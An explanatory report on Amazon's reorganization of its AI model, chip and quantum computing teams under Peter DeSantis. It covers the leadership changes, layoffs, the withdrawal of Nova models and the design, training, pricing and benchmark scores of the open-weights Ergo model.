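# Amazon's organization for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis

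## What Amazon announced in December 2025, and what it had before

Peter DeSantis runs the part of Amazon that builds the company's large AI models, designs its computer chips and works on a quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations that ordinary computers can't. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced the group in a memo to employees on 17 December 2025, which Amazon published the same day. The group began work around the turn of the year. Before the announcement, DeSantis already ran the chip work, along with much of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet. Another senior vice president, Rohit Prasad, led the work on AI models.

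Jassy said the group would consist of the division that makes Amazon's Nova family of AI models, the company's chip designers, and its quantum computing work. Amazon calls the Nova division AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system with human ability across most intellectual work. The name expresses an ambition, as Amazon has not built such a system. The chip designers are responsible for Graviton, a general-purpose processor; Trainium, a line of chips for AI; and Nitro, the hardware that handles virtualization, networking and security in AWS's data centres. DeSantis would report directly to Jassy. Pieter Abbeel, who is also a professor of AI and robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, would lead frontier model research, the team within AGI that builds the base model. He would also keep his existing work with Amazon's robotics group.

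Jassy announced Prasad's departure near the end of the memo. He presented it as Prasad's own decision, effective at the end of the year, and credited him with twelve models. GeekWire had interviewed Prasad two weeks earlier at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, and he gave no hint that he was leaving. He did complain that Silicon Valley portrays AGI, a term in his own title, as "some kind of a god power". Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, discussed the news alongside two years of press reports that Amazon's AI work had fallen behind. Jassy did not connect the change of leader to the state of the models, so any link between them is inference.

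Jassy gave two reasons for the new group. He wrote that Amazon often starts a business wherever in the company a customer first needs it and decides later where it fits best, and that several of its new technologies had reached that "inflection point". He also cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure", but gave no example or figure. The cloud business stayed in AWS under its chief executive, Matt Garman, so the reorganization put models and chips under one manager and left cloud software under another. It also added quantum computing to the new group, though Jassy gave no technical reason for doing so.

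### Models, tokens and accelerators

The potential gain from optimizing a model and a chip together depends on what each does. A model is a very long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. For instance, it can turn a question, coded as numbers, into the next word of an answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, divides a model into its architecture (the shape of the calculation) and its weights (the values set by training). Engineers also call the weights parameters, and their number is a rough guide to a model's size, with large models having hundreds of billions.

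A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

Training sets the model's parameters. Computers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the actual next token, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples chosen for a particular task. Inference is the use of the finished model to generate a response to a request. Developers pay for most of the training before they have anything to sell, but they pay for inference with every token. Customers also pay for Nova by the token, for both the text they send and the text they receive, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Nova 2?*.

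Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Trainium is Amazon's alternative.

Designers who know in advance which model a chip will run can fit the chip to that model, but this makes the chip less flexible. According to *Exstill*, a chip built for one model is lean and fast but becomes obsolete as soon as the model changes. A GPU can run any model, but that flexibility adds to the cost of each token. The paper's design is a compromise that fixes the architecture in the silicon but lets the weights change. Any company that wants its chip designers and model researchers to work together has to choose how specialized to make its chips.

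Some developers release open-weights models, meaning they publish the weights so that other people can reuse, modify or adapt the model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such releases. Nova was closed, meaning Amazon kept the weights and sold access, mainly through Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. Amazon has not disclosed how many parameters its strongest Nova model has, according to *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently.

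### The case DeSantis made

In an interview that Amazon published early in 2026, when the group still had no official name, DeSantis gave some of the reasoning that Jassy had left out. He expected models to keep getting bigger, and building them takes a lot of capital and computing. If Amazon's own chips provide that computing more cheaply, the same budget pays for more training. Chips take many years to build, so their designers have to guess what models will look like by the time a chip arrives, and the researchers building the models can help them guess better. DeSantis thought the effects of quantum computing were many years off, and expected the chip team's experience to help with eventually producing a quantum chip in quantity.

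He qualified this by saying that the model and chip teams would be "loosely coupled, not tightly coupled", so that each could help the other without slowing it down. That sounds more like sharing forecasts and early access to hardware than designing a chip for one model, and such benefits are hard to see from outside. They may not require a common boss. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion, had already agreed to train on Trainium, as Goldman noted, and a customer like that can also tell chip designers where models are heading. The case for the new group depends on an in-house team doing this better than an outside customer could. Because chips take years to develop, the first year could show, at most, how existing chips helped the models and very little about how model research helped new chips.

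DeSantis's background was in infrastructure, not AI research. He earned a degree in economics and computer science at Dartmouth College and joined Amazon in 1998, when it was mainly an online bookshop. Before AWS existed, he led the distributed systems engineering group, whose work became the foundation of the cloud business, according to CRN's *Top AWS Engineer Elevated To Elite Amazon Leadership Team*. In 2006 he launched Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the service that rents out virtual servers, as its general manager, and over the following years he added storage, networking and monitoring services around it. In 2015 he led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's chips, and he has managed it ever since. From 2016 to 2021 he ran AWS's global infrastructure, meaning its data centres and the equipment and supply chains behind them, according to Dartmouth's *Peter DeSantis*. His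 last post before the memo was head of AWS Utility Computing, which covered computing, storage, databases, analytics and some AI services. He said chips were the part of the new portfolio he knew best. For experience with models he had to rely on Abbeel, who had joined in 2024 when Amazon hired the founders of his robotics startup, Covariant, and licensed its software.

### The models he took over

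Amazon formed the AGI organization in the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Amazon had nothing comparable, and Jassy asked Prasad, until then head scientist of the voice assistant Alexa, to build a competitive model. Prasad brought about 8,000 of the 10,000 people who had worked under him at Alexa, a former senior Alexa employee told The Information for *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team*. Amazon also hired outsiders, including David Luan and four other founders of Adept, a startup that developed AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), in June 2024, as reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). But most of the staff came from Alexa, whose original version used older methods. It combined small models with thousands of handwritten rules that matched a spoken command to an action.

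The most detailed account of the early work is Goldman (2024), *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen former employees. One of them, a research scientist, said the language model for the new Alexa had 100 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, released in spring 2024, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The computation needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, and by that measure Meta used about three and a half times as much to train a smaller model. The scientist also said that most of the team's GPUs were Nvidia A100s, not the newer and more powerful H100s, and that the team had about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples as Meta.

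An Amazon spokesperson called these details "dated" and told Goldman that the company had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips. Both accounts can be true, since a company may have many chips but give a particular team few of the best ones. If that was the problem, putting the model builders and chip designers under one executive might ease it. The former employees stressed a lack of good training data at least as much, and owning a chip business doesn't solve that.

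Amazon released the first Nova models in early December 2024. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The second generation came out on 2 December 2025, fifteen days before Jassy's memo. Nova 2 had four models: Lite, a cheap model for everyday work; Pro, the most capable; Sonic, for spoken conversation; and Omni, which could produce images as well as text. Lite and Sonic went on general sale. Amazon offered Pro and Omni only as previews, to customers of Nova Forge, a new $100,000-a-year service that let companies mix their own data into Nova's training.

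Amazon compared Nova 2 with rival models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. On its launch page, Amazon said Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18. Those counts include ties, so Pro lost to Google's model on the other 10. The individual scores in Amazon's technical report, all percentages, show where Pro won and lost.

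| Benchmark | Task | Nova Premier (previous flagship) | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 56.9 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 17.3 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| MultiChallenge | Following instructions through a conversation | 22.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
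| τ²-bench Telecom | Customer service with software tools | 38.3 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 11.3 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

For most of these tests Amazon measured Nova itself, and either took the rivals' scores from published sources or ran the tests on them too. The telecom test is an exception, because there Artificial Analysis measured every model, and Nova 2 Pro still came out ahead of the other four. The same firm's scores for Pro in mathematics and science, at a medium reasoning setting, were each about three points below Amazon's, which is close enough to make the large gain over Nova Premier credible. (Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and customers could choose how much of this to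 pay for.)

Programming was Pro's weak area. Amazon's headline score for it on SWE-bench Verified was 70.0 per cent, achieved with extra computing during the test and Amazon's own agent software. Without these, Pro scored 61.5 per cent, about fifteen percentage points behind each of the three rivals.

Nova 2 scored near but below the leading models in outside tests. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 at medium reasoning, up from 32 for Nova Premier, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 73. Those figures appear in *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. With reasoning switched off, Nova 2 Pro scored 42. (Artificial Analysis estimates the same model's score at 14 on a later version of the index, which is not comparable with the 62.) GeekWire wrote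 that Amazon was generally seen at the time as a "fast follower" in generative AI.

Nova 2 did better on price. Running the index's tests cost about $662 with Nova 2 Pro, $817 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. These are customer prices, so they don't show why Amazon charged less. Its chips may have made the tokens cheaper to produce, or it may have accepted a thinner margin to win business for a model that trailed its rivals.

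## Who reports to whom, and how the AI teams were cut in 2026

Before December 2025, DeSantis ran Amazon's chip work within AWS and reported to Matt Garman. Garman had listed him as a direct report when he became chief executive of AWS in 2024, according to CRN's *AWS’ New CEO Garman Unveils Leadership Changes*. The quantum computing team was also part of AWS, while Prasad's AGI organization was outside it. The reorganization moved the chip and quantum teams out of AWS and combined them with the AGI organization, which Prasad was leaving, according to the news digest *Amazon's big AGI reorg decoded by Corey Quinn*.

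| Team or task | Before the memo | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI models (AGI organization) | Prasad, outside AWS | DeSantis, who reports to Jassy |
| Chip design (Annapurna Labs) | DeSantis, who reported to Garman | DeSantis, who reports to Jassy |
| Quantum computing | AWS, under Garman | DeSantis, who reports to Jassy |
| Computing, storage, databases and analytics | DeSantis, who reported to Garman | DeSantis's former deputies, in AWS under Garman |
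| Selling models through Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Renting out chips through the cloud | AWS | AWS |

The AGI organization also made the models behind Alexa, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025), so DeSantis took charge of those too. His former deputies in AWS kept their jobs and gained a few responsibilities. Dave Brown, who headed Compute and Machine Learning Services, a large part of AWS, left in the summer of 2026 after nearly 19 years. Dave Treadwell, who had run the technology platform behind Amazon's online shops, replaced him on 1 August, as Garman, Brown and Treadwell told employees.

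The products DeSantis is responsible for still reach customers mostly through AWS, which Garman runs. Customers can use Ergo, the open-weights model that Amazon released in December 2026, through Bedrock, or download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as Millward reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). They rent Trainium chips by using AWS servers, though Jassy has said that Amazon will start selling the chips themselves in 2027.

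### Budgets, and the question of a separate account

DeSantis reports directly to Jassy, the chief executive, which mainly changes who settles disputes over money. While Annapurna was part of AWS, its requests to fund new chips competed with requests for data centres, networks and other AWS projects, and Garman could rank them before Jassy saw them. DeSantis can now take the chip group's requests to Jassy himself. He can also decide whether to spend money on a longer training run or another chip design, a choice that only Jassy previously had the authority to make.

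DeSantis can't settle everything himself, because AWS still runs the data centres. The reorganization gave Amazon's researchers a more powerful advocate, but it didn't give them their own computers. If they want Trainium servers that AWS could rent to a customer, DeSantis and Garman have to agree or take the matter to Jassy. Former employees had already complained that the team building the new Alexa had few of the best GPUs.

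Priorities may also shift. AWS has good reason to judge a chip by what it does for cloud customers, while a group outside AWS can consider other buyers, including companies that run their own data centres and might otherwise have rented from AWS. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) presents Amazon's plan to sell chips directly as a result of the reorganization.

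Xie and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also claim that Annapurna now has a "distinct P&L outside of AWS". A P&L, or profit and loss account, sets a unit's revenue against its costs. They present the separate account as a consequence of the new reporting line and link to Jassy's memo. But Jassy does not mention accounts in the memo, and a unit can change bosses without getting its own account.

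Amazon's statements from the spring do not confirm the claim either. In first-quarter remarks published by Amazon (2026), Jassy put the chip business's revenue at a yearly rate of more than $20 billion. He said it would be about $50 billion "if our chips business was a stand-alone business" selling its output to AWS and other companies. His wording suggests that Amazon did not then keep its books that way. The Next Web (2026) also described the business in April as existing entirely within AWS. None of this rules out a separate account, since companies keep internal accounts that they never publish and Amazon could have set one up after April, but for now the claim rests on SemiAnalysis alone.

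If Annapurna has its own account, its profit depends on the price AWS pays it for chips. If AWS paid only what the chips cost, Annapurna would show no profit and AWS would keep the whole saving from not buying Nvidia's chips. That saving would instead appear as Annapurna's profit if AWS paid what an outside supplier would charge. Managers judged on that profit would also have a reason to serve a big customer like Anthropic before Amazon's own researchers, which would weaken the case for putting chips and models together.

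### Departures, a goal and layoffs

David Luan was the first senior AI leader to resign after the new group began work. He ran the AGI Lab, an agent-building team in San Francisco that Amazon had set up in December 2024 around several dozen people from Adept. On 24 February 2026, ten weeks after the memo, he announced on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of the week. He wrote, without blaming the reorganization, that Amazon had offered him chances to take on more, but that with AGI "so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities (Bonifield, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*, 2026).

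Jassy announced the reorganization on 17 December 2025, before Prasad left at the end of that month and Luan left in February 2026. Some later reports put these events in the wrong order. According to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*, Prasad and Luan both left and Amazon "then" placed its AGI work under DeSantis. This makes the reorganization look like a response to Luan's exit, but he had already spent about two months in the new structure.

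On 17 June, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very ...", and that he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) summarized this as a hope of closing the gap within a year. DeSantis's statement was weaker than that, because a model can be in the conversation while still trailing the leaders, and he named no benchmark or rival to measure progress against. Still, it is the closest the group has to a public deadline, which would fall around June 2027.

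The admission fits the outside tests that had put Nova 2 Pro below the leading models. DeSantis also had a reason to think Amazon could recover from a late start, because he thought AI still had far to improve. At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said the same day that AI needed "a couple more orders of magnitude" of improvement, or roughly a hundredfold, before it became truly interesting, according to Amazon.

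Five weeks later, on 22 July, Amazon confirmed layoffs in the AGI organization but did not disclose how many. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reported that staff under Adeeb Shanaa, the vice president for AGI data services, and Vishal Sharma, the vice president for AGI information, had written on online forums that they had lost their jobs. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that the cuts also reached people who customized models and people who worked on post-training, the later rounds of training that shape how a finished model responds. Amazon had already eliminated 16,000 jobs in January and had made a series of smaller cuts across the company since then.

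The cuts in data services are the hardest to explain, because former employees had named a lack of good training data as a main weakness of Amazon's early work on models. Amazon may have found a better or cheaper source of data by 2026, but it has not said so.

In the same week, Amazon confirmed that it was closing the AGI Lab's San Francisco site. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left, GeekWire reported, citing The Information. The remaining staff could look for other jobs at Amazon. Amazon kept selling the lab's main product, Nova Act, a model and service for operating a web browser. Abbeel's Frontier Model Research (FMR) team also continued.

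### Which Nova models are left

On 28 July Business Insider reported, citing people inside Amazon, that the company was winding down most of its Nova models and moving the resources to one new model from FMR. The report named Premier (the former flagship), Nova 2 Omni, Canvas (which generates images) and Reel (which generates video). Employees said these were in "keep the lights on" mode, in which Amazon maintains a product but does little to develop it.

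AWS had begun retiring three of the four in March. On Bedrock, a model first becomes "Legacy", which closes it to new customers and new fine-tuning, and AWS switches it off at least six months later. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Premier and the first version of the speech model Sonic became Legacy on 13 March, and Canvas and Reel followed on 30 March. The end dates were all in September, so customers got about the minimum notice.

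| Model or service | Position after the withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Nova Canvas and Nova Reel | Ended 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Sonic (first version) | Ended 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Premier | Legacy, with an end date of 14 September 2026 |
| Nova 2 Omni | Reportedly maintained only; no end date |
| Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic | Active, and reportedly still in development |
| Nova Forge and Nova Act | Reportedly still in development |
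| Nova 2 Pro | Unclear; a preview when announced |
| First-generation Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | No end date on AWS's lists |

A later AWS page, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, lists Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic among the models already switched off but doesn't include Premier. AWS's *Nova Premier* page gives the September end date, but also gives 31 October as the earliest possible end. AWS evidently meant to retire Premier in the autumn, but its documents don't establish the day. eWeek included Nova 2 Pro neither among the models in maintenance nor among those still in development.

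Some of these withdrawals were routine. AWS retires models from Anthropic, Meta and others under the same rules, usually once something newer is available. Nova 2 Sonic had replaced the first Sonic. Amazon had said in its Nova 2 technical report that the small Nova 2 Lite beat Premier at multi-step problems and agent work, at a seventh of the cost, so few customers would have had a reason to stay with Premier.

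With images and video, Amazon gave up kinds of product as well as old versions. None of the four Nova 2 models could generate video, so Reel had no successor in the range. Omni could generate images, but Amazon reportedly stopped developing it while it was still in preview.

### Focus or retreat

Amazon said the July cuts were about focus. A spokesperson called building large models "one of the most important things we're working on" and said the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", in a statement quoted at length in Millward (2026), *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*. Critics thought Amazon was giving up. The Next Web wrote that Amazon had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself", and Constantin (2026), in the same outlet's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, called the withdrawals "product-level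 proof of a retreat". The harshest criticism was in Wilkins (2026), *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*.

The critics had considerable evidence. Within eight months Amazon had lost the head of its AGI organization and the head of the AGI Lab, then closed the lab's site and stopped developing its image and video models. Meanwhile it was investing heavily in other ways to make money from AI. Stan put its investment in Anthropic at $33 billion, and GeekWire noted a $1 billion programme to place AWS engineers with customers who were building agents. Amazon has less need for a leading model of its own because it can sell Anthropic's models on Bedrock and owns part of Anthropic.

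The strongest evidence in July that Amazon was still developing AI models was the survival of FMR. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* concluded from this that Amazon was moving resources and had not left the race. Business Insider's sources had said that Amazon was aiming to show the new model at re:Invent, and FMR released Ergo there on 1 December. Because Amazon trained and released a new model, the claim that it had quit was wrong, at least for large language models.

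Amazon's account is still incomplete. "What matters most for customers" is hard to test because Amazon published no figures for how many people used Canvas or Reel, or for what the AGI Lab cost. The critics were also right that Amazon was behind, which DeSantis had admitted, and it was still behind in December. Amazon (2026) scored Ergo well below the current closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though above their predecessors, on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. The fairest description is that Amazon narrowed its range and kept its main ambition. It now has fewer chances to succeed, because if a model from FMR disappoints, Amazon will have little else in development at that level.

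### One leader for three fields

DeSantis argued at VivaTech that chip designers and model researchers lose time when they don't talk. If the designers don't tell the researchers which features are coming, the researchers start studying how to use them only when the chips arrive, "and then you're waiting months and months". A common boss can make sure they talk, but Amazon could also have asked for regular meetings and left Annapurna in AWS.

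The stronger argument for a single leader is that he can make unpopular choices. AWS scheduled the first Nova withdrawals less than three months after Jassy's memo, and by the summer most of the effort went into one model. Prasad, who had spent two years building twelve models, might have found those choices harder to make. It is impossible to know whether he would have made the same choices, or how much of the decision was DeSantis's own.

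DeSantis lacks research experience, so he can't easily judge a research plan. But Amazon's models trailed their rivals under Prasad, who was a scientist, and a manager from infrastructure may be better at what large training runs demand, such as getting tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably. With Prasad and Luan gone, DeSantis depends heavily on Abbeel, who made his name in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and still splits his time with Amazon's robotics group. If Abbeel chooses the wrong approach, there are now fewer people senior enough to say so.

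It is harder to judge how much the loss of researchers has hurt Amazon. More than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, have left, but they specialized in agents that use a browser, and a separate team, FMR, builds the main model. Amazon has not reported how many people have left FMR. The layoffs could still make hiring harder, since researchers with several offers will notice that Amazon closed a lab after about nineteen months.

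DeSantis used to run all of AWS Utility Computing as well as the chip work, and Jassy presented the new job as a way to free him from most of that, so the worry about divided attention is partly mistaken. But the chip business is the part he knows best, and it already has large customers to satisfy and revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, while quantum computing is years from making money. A busy manager would be tempted to put the chips first, even though Amazon is furthest behind in models.

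## Ergo: how the first new model works and how well it does

While Amazon was withdrawing most of the Nova models, FMR was building Ergo, a model for programming and agent work. Ergo reads and writes only text, so it can't take in a screenshot or a diagram, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Ergo*. Amazon lists English as the model's language on Hugging Face.

Amazon describes Ergo as one of the fastest and cheapest models available. An agent may call its model hundreds of times in a single job, so the price of each call matters more than for a chatbot, and much of Ergo's design is meant to keep that price down.

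### 256 experts, eight at a time

Ergo is a transformer, the usual design for a language model. It turns each token into a list of 8,192 numbers and passes the list through 64 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each of 262,144 possible next tokens. These figures come from *深拆 Amazon Ergo* (郑 [Zheng], 2026), a part-by-part description of the design published by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone.

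In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses every parameter, so a model twice as big costs roughly twice as much to run. A mixture of experts avoids this by replacing the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. The name is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Training determines what each one handles.

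Ergo's first layer is dense. Each of the other 63 has 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A small network called the router scores the 256 experts for each token, and the eight highest-scoring experts process it. The layer then sums their outputs, weighted by score, and adds the shared expert's output.

Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5 per cent, to process any one token. The routed experts hold about 1.08 trillion parameters, nearly 98 per cent of the model, or about 67 million each. Each token uses eight of these experts in each of 63 layers, which comes to about 34 billion parameters. The shared experts add 8.5 billion and attention adds 9.7 billion. Most of the rest of the 55 billion are in the first layer and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers.

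This saves computation but no memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so a server has to keep all of them loaded.

Other developers used the same approach before Amazon did. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token.

### Keeping the numbers under control

An expert multiplies the token's list of numbers by one table of parameters, applies a function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second table. Ergo uses the squared ReLU function, f(x) = max(0, x)², which turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones, so −3 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9. A common alternative, SwiGLU, needs a third table, which adds computation to each expert.

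Squaring has a drawback, because it makes large numbers much larger. Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, but the second expert's output is 50 times as large. The second expert then contributes more than five times as much as the first, despite its much lower weight. Ergo therefore rescales each expert's output to a standard size before applying the router's weights. Rescaling afterwards would cancel the router's 0.1 along with the unwanted factor of 50.

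The same kind of trouble can build up from layer to layer. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, known as the residual stream, and after dozens of layers the total can become large and unstable. Ergo has a gated residual stream. For each of the 8,192 numbers in the list, training sets a gate that fixes the mix of old total and new output:

new total = a × old total + b × layer output

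Zheng reports that the weights preserve variance, meaning the numbers stay about as spread out after mixing as before. The usual way to do this is to choose a and b so that a² + b² = 1. Ergo also keeps the running total at 32-bit precision, higher than that of most of its parameters, and rescales the numbers before and after both parts of every layer.

These measures reduce the risk that a long and expensive training run goes wrong partway through, but they don't give a model any new ability. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* likewise describes training stability as a key design concern, because Arcee's engineers had little time and computing power.

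### A context of a million tokens

Ergo's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, and a single response can be up to 128,000 tokens long. A programming agent can fill a large window quickly because it has to keep track of a project's files, test results and everything it has already tried.

Long contexts use a lot of memory because attention compares each new token with stored data about the earlier ones, called the KV cache. In a simple design, every layer stores this data for the entire text. In Ergo, only one layer in four does, for a total of 16 global layers. The other 48 layers are local and use a sliding window that covers only the last 512 tokens.

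By Zheng's figures, each layer stores 2 kibibytes (KiB) per token at 8-bit precision, so the 16 global layers need 32 KiB per token, or about 32 gibibytes (GiB) for the full million. The 48 local layers never store more than 512 tokens each, so together they add only about 48 mebibytes. If all 64 layers were global, they would need 128 GiB. Every user's conversation needs its own cache, so a server can hold about four times as many very long conversations in the same memory.

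The drawback is that information more than 512 tokens back reaches the current token mainly through the global layers. These layers have to connect a function in one file with an instruction the user gave an hour ago. Trinity Large also alternates between local and global attention and, like Ergo, encodes token positions only in its local layers. So Amazon chose a design that others had already tried at scale, which was sensible for a team in a hurry.

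### How Amazon trained it

Amazon says it built the training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*). Counting back from the release puts the start of the work at about the time DeSantis's new group began, so Ergo is almost entirely a product of the reorganized company. Amazon did the main training on GPUs and part of the post-training on Trainium.

Before the full run, FMR trained a set of smaller models and measured how their loss fell as it spent more computation on them. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better.) The team extended the curve to predict Ergo's loss. It predicted 0.1562 on code and got 0.1559. On documents it predicted 0.4311 and got 0.4301. Both results were about 0.2 per cent lower than predicted. This is good evidence that FMR understood its training process, and a team that can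 forecast this well can test ideas on small models before paying to train a big one.

Amazon also compared Ergo's base model with Kimi K2 Base, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon estimates that Kimi would need 19.6 times as much training computation to match Ergo's loss on code, and 5.9 times as much on documents. Zheng points out that these ratios don't measure how fast Ergo runs.

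There are reasons to discount these large ratios. Kimi K2 dates from 2025, and Amazon compares Ergo with a much newer Kimi model in the rest of its results. A model also predicts code better if its training text contained more code, so some of the difference between 19.6 and 5.9 may come from Amazon's mix of data rather than a better method. The ratios don't give the size of the training run, which depends on the number of training tokens as well as the 55 billion active parameters.

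Amazon says it kept data from its internal test tasks out of Ergo's training, which matters for interpreting the test results.

### Licence, price and the work of running it

Under the main licence terms, as Paul describes them, anyone may download Ergo for free and run, fine-tune, modify or share it, including in commercial products, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. The licence is Amazon's own, not a standard open-source one, so a company's lawyers will have to read it before its engineers use the model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) lists the licence and performance as trade-offs for businesses.

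The download is attractive to anyone who built a product on Nova Canvas or Nova Reel and got about six months' notice of the model's withdrawal, because a customer with a copy of Ergo can keep using it even if Bedrock stops offering it.

Running that copy takes powerful hardware. The smallest version, which stores the experts' parameters in about 4 bits each, is 626 gigabytes, and the 16-bit version is 2.22 terabytes. (Hugging Face's page description puts Ergo at 598 billion parameters, probably because the site counts two 4-bit parameters packed into one byte as one.) TechCrunch's launch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily companies could run the model themselves at first, since Amazon had optimized it for its own chips.

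Engineers could not reuse existing GPU programs for mixtures of experts to run Ergo, because those programs assumed SwiGLU and had no step for rescaling each expert's output. According to Zheng, Amazon worked with vLLM, an open-source project whose software many companies use to serve models, on a new program for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In one operation, the program sends tokens to the experts, does the calculations, rescales the outputs and combines them, without writing the intermediate results back to memory. In a post written by FMR and a company called Inferact, vLLM announced that its software supported Ergo from the first day.

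That work seems to have resolved much of TechCrunch's doubt, at least for specialists. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by ModelIndex, lists nine providers selling access to Ergo two days after its release. Ordinary companies will probably rent it from one of them.

Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Cached input, meaning text already processed in an earlier call, costs only $0.03 per million tokens. This is the most important price for agents. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and sends the same 200,000 tokens of project files and history each time. Those 20 million tokens would cost $20 at the full input price, but about $0.60 if nearly all of them came from the cache.

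The cheapest provider in ModelIndex's list charged $0.90 and $2.70, 10% less than Amazon. Because Amazon published the weights, other companies can sell its model for less than it does, without using Amazon's chips.

### What the benchmarks measure

Amazon published Ergo's scores on twelve benchmarks. Nine are public, and the other three are internal tests called FMR-Bench, which Amazon built from real tasks across its businesses, from retail to chip design. Of these three, AI SWE covers software engineering, Ultra Long Horizon covers very long tasks, and Code Quality grades programs against a list of criteria.

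The table compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open rival, and with three current closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A dagger marks a score from a third-party leaderboard. Amazon measured all the other scores itself.

| Benchmark | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon internal | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
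| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon internal | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality | Amazon internal | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9† | 62.3† | 65.5† |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2† | 65.2† | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | Coding | 23.5 | 24.1 | 63.5† | 68.8 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
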